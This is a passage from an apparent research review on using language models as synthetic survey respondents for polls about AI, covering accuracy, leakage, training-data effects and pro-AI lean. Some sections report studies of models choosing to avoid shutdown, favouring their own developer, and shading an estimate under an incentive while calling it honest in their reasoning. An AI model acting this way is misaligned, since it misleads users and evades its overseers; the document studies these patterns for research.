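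Giving the simulations more information did not make them any less hyper-rational. In the economic games, they still chose the most profitable option too consistently.

Three of the paper's authors founded Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They have published their code, and qualified researchers can apply for the survey responses but not the interviews.

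### Why the two studies give different impressions

Park and colleagues' score of 72.8% is a much larger improvement over guessing than Peng and colleagues' score of 0.748, because the two studies scored answers differently. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so random answers earned 0.629. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, and random answers earned 35%.

The correlations also differ because, as Peng and colleagues note, the 2024 version of the interview study calculated them across questions for each person, whereas their own study calculated them across people for each question. An invented example, in which three people rate three statements from 1 to 7, shows how much this matters.

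| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Every twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should test their products for safety | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| AI makes daily life easier | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| AI systems have feelings | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In each column, the person's answers have a perfect correlation of 1 with their twin's, because everyone ranks the statements in the same order. In each row, the twins' answers are all the same, so they can't show who agrees more than whom. A twin that reflects only which statements are popular can therefore score very well on the column measure. Similarly, in the personality test, demographic personas reached a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores, but their average error was exactly the same as if the researchers had given everyone the sample's average.

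The choice of questions also matters. Peng and colleagues built their twins from tests of personality and reasoning, then asked them about subjects as remote as luxury shopping. Park and colleagues predicted each answer to the General Social Survey from the person's other answers to it, and a person's view on one government programme is a good clue to their view on another. This can't be the whole explanation, because predictions from the interview alone were just as good as those from the survey answers, and the researchers had removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. But the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

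The results agree more closely when the task has little to do with the background data. In the economic games, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.27 with demographic traits and 0.29 with all the data the researchers had. Extra information about a person seems to help when it is related to the question. If so, a twin built from an interview about family, work and religion would be of limited use for a poll on AI, and it would be better to ask about AI in the interview. The interview need not be long, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

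### Party labels and rare combinations

Most silicon samples are based on a short list of traits rather than interviews. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an unfinished draft, examines how models use such a list. The researchers gave more than two dozen models the traits of participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and compared the models' answers on 30 policy issues with the participants' own. The models relied heavily on party and much less on the other traits. When the researchers placed all respondents on a single left-right scale, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones for 26 of 27 models. All the models were also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats.

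This causes problems when a person's traits suggest opposing views. The draft's example is the survey's 121 Black Republicans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, correctly predicted which side their majority took on only 15 of the 30 issues, no better than tossing a coin. For Republicans as a whole, it was right on 24. The draft concludes that models cannot simulate rare profiles, although sellers often present hard-to-reach groups as the best use of synthetic respondents.

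Their evidence doesn't support so strong a verdict. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 30 points for all Republicans, so by this measure the model did slightly better with the rare group. With only 121 people, the survey may also be wrong about which side had the majority on closely divided issues. The safer conclusion is that the model did badly with Republicans generally, and that for Black Republicans its errors more often changed which side was ahead.

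The draft also tested whether the order of traits such as age and party matters, by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. The gap between the highest and lowest support for a policy ranged from 6 to 20 points, and was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 issues. The largest gap was on allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where support ranged from 21% to 41%.

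The highest and lowest of 100 results make the method look less stable than it usually is. On most issues the standard deviation was about 2 points, so a researcher who used one random order would typically have landed within a few points of the average. Newer models may also vary less. But a researcher who tried many orders and reported the most convenient one could move the result by more than a poll's margin of error without changing any facts about the respondents. Averaging over several random orders is an easy precaution, as it is for the order of answer options.

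### What this could do to a poll about AI

Most of these measurements concern other subjects, so applying them to AI is an inference. Both faults are still likely to matter in polls about AI. In 2025, for example, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Exaggerating the true gap would do little harm, since tripling a 1-point gap makes it only 3 points. The greater danger is that a model uses the party label to fill in missing information. It might extend the pattern from other kinds of regulation, on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely, and produce a gap of 20 or 30 points. A ministry or campaign might then design its policy around a partisan conflict that does not exist.

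The parties do differ on other AI questions, with a 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast. A simulation that showed a 40-point gap would have the direction right, which could make the error harder to notice. The mega-study's evidence on how well twins would rank individuals on such questions is mixed, because correlations tended to be higher for outcomes about people's interactions with technology and lower for political outcomes, and opinions on AI policy belong to both groups.

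Simulations are also likely to miss people without an opinion. In a test on approval of President Trump, the best model almost never answered "don't know", compared with about 3% of people, according to *Real polling asks real people, unlike synthetic sampling*. Losing 3% barely changes a poll, but up to a third of Americans were not sure on some of Pew's questions about AI. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, reports that many Americans expressed no opinion either way in any of seven situations where they might learn that AI had been involved, such as in writing a speech or a song. Hyper-rationality would make this problem worse, because a persona with a language model's knowledge of AI has little reason to be unsure about it.

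Flattening could make a simulated sample overstate or understate the share of people with mixed feelings. If the model's default answer to Pew's question is "equally concerned and excited", the sample will have too many of them. Verasight saw this kind of clustering on a health care question, where every synthetic respondent chose one of the two middle answers. If the default is "more concerned than excited", the 37% who feel both equally could nearly disappear from the sample.

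When a survey asks about hopes and fears separately, a model may also misjudge how many people have both. In the British survey by Enock and Margetts, at least 47% of respondents must have been both enthusiastic and worried about chatbots, and the share would be about 54% if the two feelings were unrelated. In the study by Park and colleagues, answers to different questions were linked about three times as strongly among demographic personas as among people. A model that treated enthusiasm and worry as opposites would put the share with both feelings close to the 47% minimum.

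## What the training data contain about AI, and when they end

When a persona contains too little information to determine someone's view of AI, the model gives its default answer. That default comes largely from what people have written about AI, and most people have written nothing about it. The text also ends at the training cut-off, and public opinion continues to change after that.

### How text becomes a default answer

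Training rewards a base model for giving high probability to the words that actually come next. Suppose a share *f* of all sentences beginning "AI's effect on jobs will be" continue favourably, and the model gives a favourable continuation the probability *p*. Its average penalty is

−*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *f*. If 70% of those sentences are favourable, the model learns to continue favourably about 70% of the time. (Post-training then changes many of these defaults.)

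*f* is a share of sentences, not people. If ten enthusiasts each publish 100 favourable articles about AI and 90 worried people publish one each, 92% of the articles are favourable even though 90% of the authors are worried. People who publish nothing are left out of *f*, and a persona can't steer the model towards text they never wrote.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' opinions match the text they learned from. They chose three models with public training data and eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the text's score is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*). They scored the models' answers on a similar scale, and the correlation between the two averaged 0.88. Only about 5% of the documents from the first stage of training took a political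 side, so a small part of the text may be enough to set a model's default opinions. But each correlation rests on just eight issues, none of them about AI, and a correlation doesn't prove that changing the text would change the answers.

### Who writes about AI

AI is a common subject in training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to find text about AI, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of their main training data, but it was broad and probably caught many passing mentions.

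Companies, researchers, journalists, enthusiasts and novelists write much of the text about AI in the training data. Pew's Eileen Yam told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that much of the debate about AI takes place among insiders, industry leaders and policymakers, while about half of Americans have no college degree.

Training on text about AI distorts a simulation of public opinion more when the people who wrote the text disagree more with the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, using surveys from 2024. Pew recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so they write about AI for a living. The experts' answers represent only those who took part.

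| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

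A model that answered the first question as the experts did would be 50 points too high. In practice, a model's default answers are more likely to blend several groups' views. If the experts' views had a weight of *w* and the public's had the rest, the positive share would be 23 + 50*w* per cent, so a weight of one-fifth would cause an error of 10 points. On regulation, a model that gave only the experts' answers would be off by about 4 points. A good result on a poll about AI regulation therefore wouldn't show that the same model can simulate a poll about AI and work.

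It also matters which experts wrote the text. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private companies. Experts also overestimate how often other people interact with AI. According to Yam, nearly 80% of them thought Americans do so several times a day or almost constantly, but only 27% of adults said they did. Personas based on the experts' estimates would use AI far more often than most adults say they do.

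A wrong default does less harm when a researcher is only comparing two versions of a message. If the model is ten points too favourable to AI in both groups, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. This cancelling of errors may partly explain the result. But correlation doesn't measure the size of effects, and Park and colleagues' simulations produced effects several times too large.

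### Enthusiasm and alarm in the same data

Writing about the practical uses of AI tends to be positive. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 English-language news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. TikTok and YouTube were the most positive. News was the most negative of the five sources, but its average tone was neutral. Only 3.3% of the TikTok videos and 6.2% of the Reddit posts mentioned risks to the human side of care, such as the relationship between patients and doctors.

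The tone also became more positive over the two years. Americans' concern about AI in general did not ease in that time, so a model that estimated public opinion from this kind of text would have got the direction of change wrong.

Fiction and research on AI safety have the opposite effect. Tice and colleagues tested their influence by training small models from scratch on different text. They then asked each model to choose how to act, as an AI assistant, in scenarios where an AI could behave well or badly, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

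| Training text | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text without material about AI | 31% |
| Web text plus about 1% invented documents about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Web text plus about 1% invented documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text themselves. The harmful documents had no effect on a second set of scenarios that they didn't cover, while the favourable ones reduced bad choices there from 40% to 6%. The experiment tested how a model acts as an AI, not what opinion of AI it gives a persona, but the result makes it plausible that stories about AI shape what a model says about AI.

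A silicon sample could therefore be too favourable on some AI questions and too fearful on others. A persona would draw on the cheerful text when asked about a chatbot that explains test results, but on novels and warnings when asked about machines escaping human control. Some of that fear would match the public's, because people have seen films about the same danger. Yam reports that a notable share of people who described the risks of AI in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

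### When opinion moves after the cut-off

A model that learns the public's views perfectly can still be wrong a few months later if those views change. In January 2026, Pew asked Americans for the first time whether data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, were mostly good or mostly bad for five things. It asked again between 20 July and 9 August. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Brian Kennedy, 2026) reports how the answers changed.

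| "Mostly bad" for | January | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

If a model with a cut-off in the spring of 2026 had personas that reproduced the January column exactly, its average error on these answers would be 12.8 points by August, far more than the January survey's margin of error of 1.4 points. To remove that error, at least 12.8% of its answers to a typical question would have to change, about as many as for THESEUS on tariffs or statehood for Washington, DC.

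Greater attention may explain much of the shift. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January, 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centres, 50% a little and 25% nothing. Of those who had heard a lot, 63% called them mostly bad for the environment, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. If the people who had heard nothing had heard a little, those who had heard a little had heard a lot, and both groups had answered like the people already at those levels, the share of adults giving that answer would have risen from about 40% to 59%. That is more than enough to explain the August figure, although people who followed the subject early may differ from those who came to it later. Personas based on age, party and education wouldn't reflect greater attention or its effect on opinion, because none of those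 traits had changed.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while overall views of AI and demand for regulation held steady. An old model may therefore estimate overall views adequately but be badly out of date on a live local dispute. Without a new poll, a researcher can only guess which opinions have changed.

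Telling a model what year it is may not help it estimate that year's opinions, even for years before its cut-off. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked seven models to estimate how cybersecurity staff had answered annual surveys between 2017 and 2025. The models' estimates barely followed the changes in the real answers and were no better for years before the cut-off than for years after it. The models were old and the respondents were specialists, so newer models may do better with the general public. But researchers can't rely on a prompt that begins "It is June 2026" to produce opinions from that month.

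### Adding recent news

One remedy for outdated training data is to put recent news into the prompt or let the model search the web. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) describes the hope that models with internet access could follow shifts in opinion between polls. But when Morris and colleagues added news to THESEUS, its synthetic respondents became more alike.

Putting a news summary in every prompt may make all the personas answer like people who follow the subject. In January, 67% of adults who had heard a lot about data centres said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 38% of all adults. If every persona had answered like the well-informed group, the simulation would have overstated this share by 29 percentage points. A researcher could instead give the news only to the same proportion of personas as the proportion of the public who have heard it, but finding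 that proportion takes a survey.

News also reports leaders' views, which voters don't always share. Kennedy describes President Trump as a vocal supporter of data centres. A model trained on such reports might make its Republican personas supportive too, but 54% of real Republicans told Annenberg's interviewers that they opposed new data centres in their area.

If the model searches the web, it may find the poll. The topline will then be right because the model copied the pollster's result, without any contribution from the personas.

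### Leakage from published polls

Even without a web search, a model can match a survey because the published results were in its training data. This is called leakage, and it makes the method look more accurate than it is on old questions, such as Pew's about concern and excitement. Leakage could also explain why THESEUS did best on the most-polled questions, though another possible reason is that political party predicts those answers well.

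Asking a model to recall a poll is a poor test of whether the poll was in its training data. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes 180 attempts to get three models to recall published figures. Each prompt named the survey and question and allowed "unknown" as an answer, and the models declined every time. When the researchers insisted on a figure, two models complied, and their errors were 0.54 and 1.57 points smaller when the prompt named the survey than when it neutrally asked for an estimate.

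Those gains are smaller than they would be if the models were copying from a memorised table. On a question about having been the victim of a crime, the estimate was 8.4% with the neutral prompt and 10.1% with the survey named, which was further from the true figure of 3.9%. The test could not rule out that the models had memorised the approximate national result and adjusted it. Approximate memorisation is harder to detect than exact memorisation and could still make the national estimate more accurate.

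Training data can also contain the questionnaires themselves. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the items accurately, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a given score. A widely published scale of trust in AI might have the same problem, since a model that recognises the scale may produce a typical score instead of simulating how a particular person would answer.

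Leakage can be mistaken for prediction. Pew asked the January questions about data centres only of people who had heard of them, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) gives the percentages for that group, 53% of whom called data centres mostly bad for the environment. The 39% in the comparison with August is the share of all adults. A model that had memorised the 53% and gave it for all adults would have come within a point of August's 54%, and would seem to have predicted the change when it had only repeated a January figure.

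### Tests that a model cannot pass from memory

The simplest protection is to ask people a new question and keep the results private until the model has answered. Morris and Leff came close to this with the questions that outside researchers submitted. The test is more informative if it also includes a widely published question on the same subject. If the error is 2 points on the familiar question and 12 on the new one, memory probably explains much of the model's accuracy on the familiar one.

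A different safeguard is to withhold some of a person's survey answers from the prompt. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) divides a survey's questions into two sets, gives the model a person's answers to one set and has it predict their answers to the other. This keeps the prompt from revealing the answers, but the survey results may still have been in the training data.

Researchers can also register the simulated results before the human ones exist, as Verasight did for the Senate elections. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses a similar design and cites the Silicon Sample Benchmark, a project to predict a large study's results before they come out. The registration should fix the model version, the prompt, the weighting and the measure of error. Otherwise a researcher could run 20 versions and report only the closest.

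A model's score on polls taken after its training cut-off depends both on how well it predicts answers that are not in its training data and on how much opinion has changed since the cut-off. This makes the test harder than one on old polls, but the ministry with a draft AI law faces the same difficulty, because it needs to know what people think now.

### Countries and languages

The training data cover some publics much better than others. Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to simulate people from six countries in the World Values Survey. The main question was whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first. They measured agreement with the real respondents by Cohen's kappa,

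κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa.

Qu and Wang wrote the prompts in Japanese for Japan and in English for South Africa, which had the lower score, so neither using the local language nor using English was enough for a high score. Whether a country was Western had a correlation of 0.971 with the scores, compared with 0.101 for its language. But only two of the six countries, the United States and Sweden, counted as Western, so almost any difference between those two and the rest could produce such a result. The model is also old, and the survey dates from 2010 to 2014.

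Even for Americans, the simulation depended on information about related attitudes. In a version with only the two main answers, kappa was 0.270 when the prompt included facts such as membership in environmental groups, and zero without them. Demographic traits alone did not help the model predict who would put the environment first, and they may help little more with opinions about AI in countries that its training data cover less.

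Some survey questions have no close equivalent in the text that dominates training. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* uses Taiwanese surveys partly because they ask whether people prefer independence or unification with China, a choice that Western surveys don't offer. Questions about AI are easier to translate, but people's answers can still differ from those common in the training text. A model that applied American attitudes everywhere would predict that people in China clearly prefer safety over innovation, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not find this clear preference there.

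A model's default view of AI could also match a country's opinion by accident. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in most of the countries it polled, so a default learned from enthusiastic American engineers might fit some of those publics better than it fits Americans. Such a match would be weak evidence that the model could predict answers to the next question in the same country.

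## Whether language models lean towards AI

A language model can praise AI without having any interest in promoting its own kind, just as a model trained only on car brochures would praise cars without any stake in car sales. Researchers can measure a pro-AI lean by comparing the model's answers with people's answers or with the facts. If people rate AI as highly as the model does, the model's high rating is not a lean.

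Four patterns are easy to confuse:

- A model favours AI as a subject if it rates AI jobs, investments or policies more highly than the benchmark does.
- A model favours text written by AI if it prefers machine-written descriptions to human ones, even of products that have nothing to do with AI.
- A model favours its own developer if it treats that company more kindly than it treats others, and more kindly than other companies' models do.
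- A model repeats trained phrases if it gives stock statements about the benefits, limits or safety of AI that post-training rewarded.

A model can have any one of these biases without the others, and each would distort different surveys. A model that favours AI as a subject could mislead a ministry surveying public support for licensing powerful models. A model that favours its developer is a greater concern for a laboratory measuring trust in its own products. A preference for AI-written text could skew a campaign's test of its messages if a chatbot wrote some of them.

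### Recommendations, salaries and degrees

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested the same 11 models in three experiments with AI as the topic. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and none of them played a persona.

In the first experiment, the models answered 100 requests for five recommendations each, on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. None of the requests mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments. Nobody knows how often a good list should include AI, so the researchers call this prominence rather than bias. All the requests asked for the current "top", "best" or "most promising" options, and according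 to other research they cite, such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

The second experiment compared the models' pay estimates with actual pay in 2,004 job records from the US Department of Labor. Half the records were for AI jobs, and the researchers matched them with the other half by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models overestimated pay more for the AI jobs, by between 4.6 and 18.9 points.

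The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and left every other detail unchanged. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, although the real AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. Dividing one ratio by the other gives

1.1017 / 1.0266 ≈ 1.073,

so the models' premium for an AI title was about 7% too large.

This is good evidence that the job title itself changes the estimate, but the size of the lean is less certain. The benchmark is the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for an occupation and area, and employers may pay their AI staff well above it, so some of the apparent exaggeration could be an accurate guess at real salaries. The swap also replaced the whole title, because the records contained too few titles that differed only in the word "AI". A new title can suggest seniority or skill as well as a field.

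In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials American colleges had awarded in AI and in 15 neighbouring subjects, such as computer science and cybersecurity. Comparing AI with its neighbours helps to rule out general enthusiasm for technology. For a real count *y* and an estimate *ŷ*, the researchers measured the error as

log((1 + *ŷ*)/(1 + *y*)).

By this measure, the models overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than other programmes. The measure adds 1 to both the guessed and the real number of degrees, because the real number was zero in 209 of the 608 records. Guessing one degree for a programme that awarded none therefore counts the same as guessing 39 for a programme that awarded 19, so small errors on new programmes can produce large percentages. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the difference fell to 15% and was only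 just statistically significant.

These results all compare models' answers about AI with the facts or with their answers about other topics, but a silicon sample has to match people. If the public also overestimates AI salaries by 11%, a model with the same error would be a better synthetic respondent than an accurate one. The experiments show that models exaggerate some of AI's advantages, but it would take a survey to find out whether people do the same.

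### Attitudes towards AI and algorithms

Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) compared seven language models with people in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*. They asked the models 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. Topics included excitement, trust, safety and jobs. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models' averages ranged from 3.32 for Google's Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4, while people averaged 2.97.

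These results are mainly of historical interest, since the team tested the models around New Year 2024. The human benchmark was also weak. Its 337 participants came from two Serbian university networks and an international community of futurists, and they were given the questions in Serbian translation, while the models were given them in English. Every model scored above all three human groups, so the direction of the gap is more convincing than its size.

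A newer study shows that such attitudes can change quickly between generations of models. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted two experiments on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust a computer's advice even when it is better than a person's. They first asked eight models from 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, their trust in an algorithm and in a human expert for each of 27 tasks, from diagnosing a disease to recommending music. All eight trusted the experts more, by 5 to 31 points. Five of the models preferred the expert for every task, whereas people in the original study did so for 77% of the tasks.

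The same models behaved differently when they had to bet $100 on either an expert or an algorithm, after seeing ten predictions by each and the true outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on it half the time. When the predictions were about students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm in 70% of trials.

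In January 2026 the researchers repeated both experiments with six newer models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average difference in trust between the algorithm and the expert had almost vanished, and only GPT-5's was statistically significant, in favour of the algorithm. But all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance. Both can be true if a model rates the algorithm slightly higher on many tasks and much lower on a few. The newer models also bet more accurately, though they still slightly preferred the algorithm.

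Bo and colleagues conclude that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people, who do have these biases. When asked directly, a chatbot from 2024 would have expressed fairly realistic scepticism about algorithms, but its successor would not. Trust in an algorithm isn't the same as an opinion on AI policy, though, and small changes in wording affected the answers here too. The 2024 models expressed less trust in an "LLM agent" than in an "algorithm", and more in an "expert algorithm".

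### Harsher blame for driverless cars

Models can also judge machines more severely than they judge people in the same situation. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of fatal crashes in which either a human or an automated system was driving. One scenario came from an earlier study of 325 Chinese participants. The researchers wrote another so that the models could not have read about it, and also gave it to 259 people in China. In the new scenario, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. The table shows average blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

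| Scenario and respondent | Automated system | Human driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scenario, people | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 |
| Earlier scenario, GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 |
| New scenario, people | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 |
| New scenario, GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 |
| New scenario, GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 |

In the new scenario, GPT-4 blamed the machine almost exactly as much as people did on average, but it blamed the human driver much less. The gap between its blame for the machine and for the driver was therefore nearly twice as large as people's. Its answers also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with about 2.5 for people. In the earlier scenario, GPT-3.5 did not blame the machine significantly more than the human.

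The question about automated driving asked about the system "and its manufacturer", so some of the blame may have been for the company. Both models are also old, and the answers date from 2023. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general bias in favour of machines. It seems more likely that a model's answers depend on the subject, so that the same model can be enthusiastic about AI careers and harsh about AI accidents, as much human writing is.

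In another experiment, the team used accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree. GPT-4 rated a driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's, as Americans had done in an earlier study. But the Americans also rated the car's action as more intentional, while GPT-4 rated it as less intentional. GPT-4 usually explained that driverless cars follow programmed algorithms and have no intentions or consciousness. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't match the public's view, which is what a poll is meant to measure.

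### A preference for text written by AI

*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) bases its experiment on studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. The researchers collected descriptions of 109 products from an online shop and abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write alternatives. Various models then chose between the human and machine-written versions, shown in both orders. The researchers also asked human assistants to choose without knowing which was which.

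| Machine-written text | GPT-4 chose it | Human assistants chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 88% | 28% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-4 | 77% | 60% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 46% |

The human choices matter because a model might prefer GPT-4's text just because it is better written. The research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, and Laurito and colleagues call that result inconclusive. For the products, they clearly disagreed with the model. The human baseline was small, with 214 choices for GPT-4's product descriptions, and research assistants aren't typical shoppers. GPT-4 also picked the first product about 75% of the time, which probably hid part of its preference, since the machine-written text came second in half of the comparisons.

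A model's preference for AI-written text is not evidence of its opinion of AI, and the preference would affect a silicon sample indirectly. Suppose a campaign asks a thousand synthetic respondents which of two slogans is more convincing, one written by its staff and the other by a chatbot. The chatbot's slogan could win because of its style and then do badly with voters. The risk would be the same whether the slogans were about pensions or AI.

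### Favouring the company that made the model

The evidence that some models favour their own developer is recent and fairly strong. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them in response to 25 prompts. Other models scored how favourable each response was. The researchers registered the main analysis in advance.

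A simple comparison of scores would be unfair, because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are gentler about everything. The analysis therefore treats each score as a sum,

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + *θ*·*χ* + error,

where *χ* is ½ if the story is about the model's own developer and −½ if it isn't. The number *θ* then measures how much more favourable a company's models are about their own company, after allowing for everything else. It would be 1 if the models were entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about the others.

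| Developer | Estimated partiality (*θ*) |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the last three are compatible with no partiality. At each of the four companies whose models showed an effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be improving, that newer ones may be better at noticing when they are being tested, or that the pattern is a coincidence.

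They also offer three possible causes. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation, or it may have done so by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. A model may also have developed the tendency without being trained to, as a means to some other goal. Their experiment can't distinguish between these causes, and the first two don't require the model to have goals of its own.

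A model's partiality to its developer can affect its answers to questions about AI in general. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favourable when the company was Google. The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked whether any company would reach AGI with language models and mentioned one company only by tagging it in a quoted tweet. The comparison between developers isn't quite fair, because the team developed most of its tests by trying them on Claude models first.

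Naming a survey's sponsor could cause the same problem. If a prompt names Anthropic as the sponsor of a poll about AI, a Claude model's personas might be more optimistic about AI than if it named OpenAI. These experiments did not test personas, but researchers can easily check for this effect by changing the sponsor's name.

Asking the model whether it is biased is not a reliable check. In another of the team's tests, a user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that money would go to a good cause if the figure was below 40 million. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly calling its figures honest in its reasoning. When asked about the AI bubble, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their answers.

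### What post-training contributes

Three of the four patterns could come from the training text, from post-training or from both. The fourth, trained phrases, comes from post-training by definition and can affect survey results. When Chu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about the earlier crash scenario, it answered with a neutral 5 in 24% of cases, and in 42% when the question was about its negative feelings. It often added that a language model has no real emotions. In a table of results, such a 5 looks like a moderate view, although it is closer to a refusal. GPT-4 gave the neutral answer in only 2% of cases overall, so the problem may be smaller in later models.

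*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which post-training amplified imbalances of opinion in the training text. To illustrate with invented figures, if 60% of the relevant text is favourable to AI, a base model would give a favourable answer about 60% of the time, but its assistant version might do so 90% of the time. This fits the tendency of post-trained models to repeat their most likely answer. Post-training could therefore turn a slight pro-AI majority in the text into a strong pro-AI lean in the model, even if the company never rewarded favourable statements about AI.

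In the same experiments, further training did not always remove an existing preference. Whether it did depended on the method and on the mix of opinions in the text. Preferences could also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. This weakens the argument that a lean must reflect reality if models from many companies share it. Trabelsi and colleagues similarly note that the 11 models in their own study are not independent of one another.

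They also suggest ways post-training could make models lean towards AI in particular. The instructions companies give their models usually describe them as AI assistants, and human raters tend to reward answers that sound helpful, ambitious or agreeable. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. All 11 models it used had already learned to follow instructions, so its results can't show how they would have answered before post-training.

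### When the model's opinion becomes the persona's

A lean in the model's own answers is harmless to a silicon sample if it disappears when the model plays a persona. Let *L* be the difference between the model's own answer and the public's, and let *c* be the share of that difference that remains when the model answers as other people. The error in the sample is then

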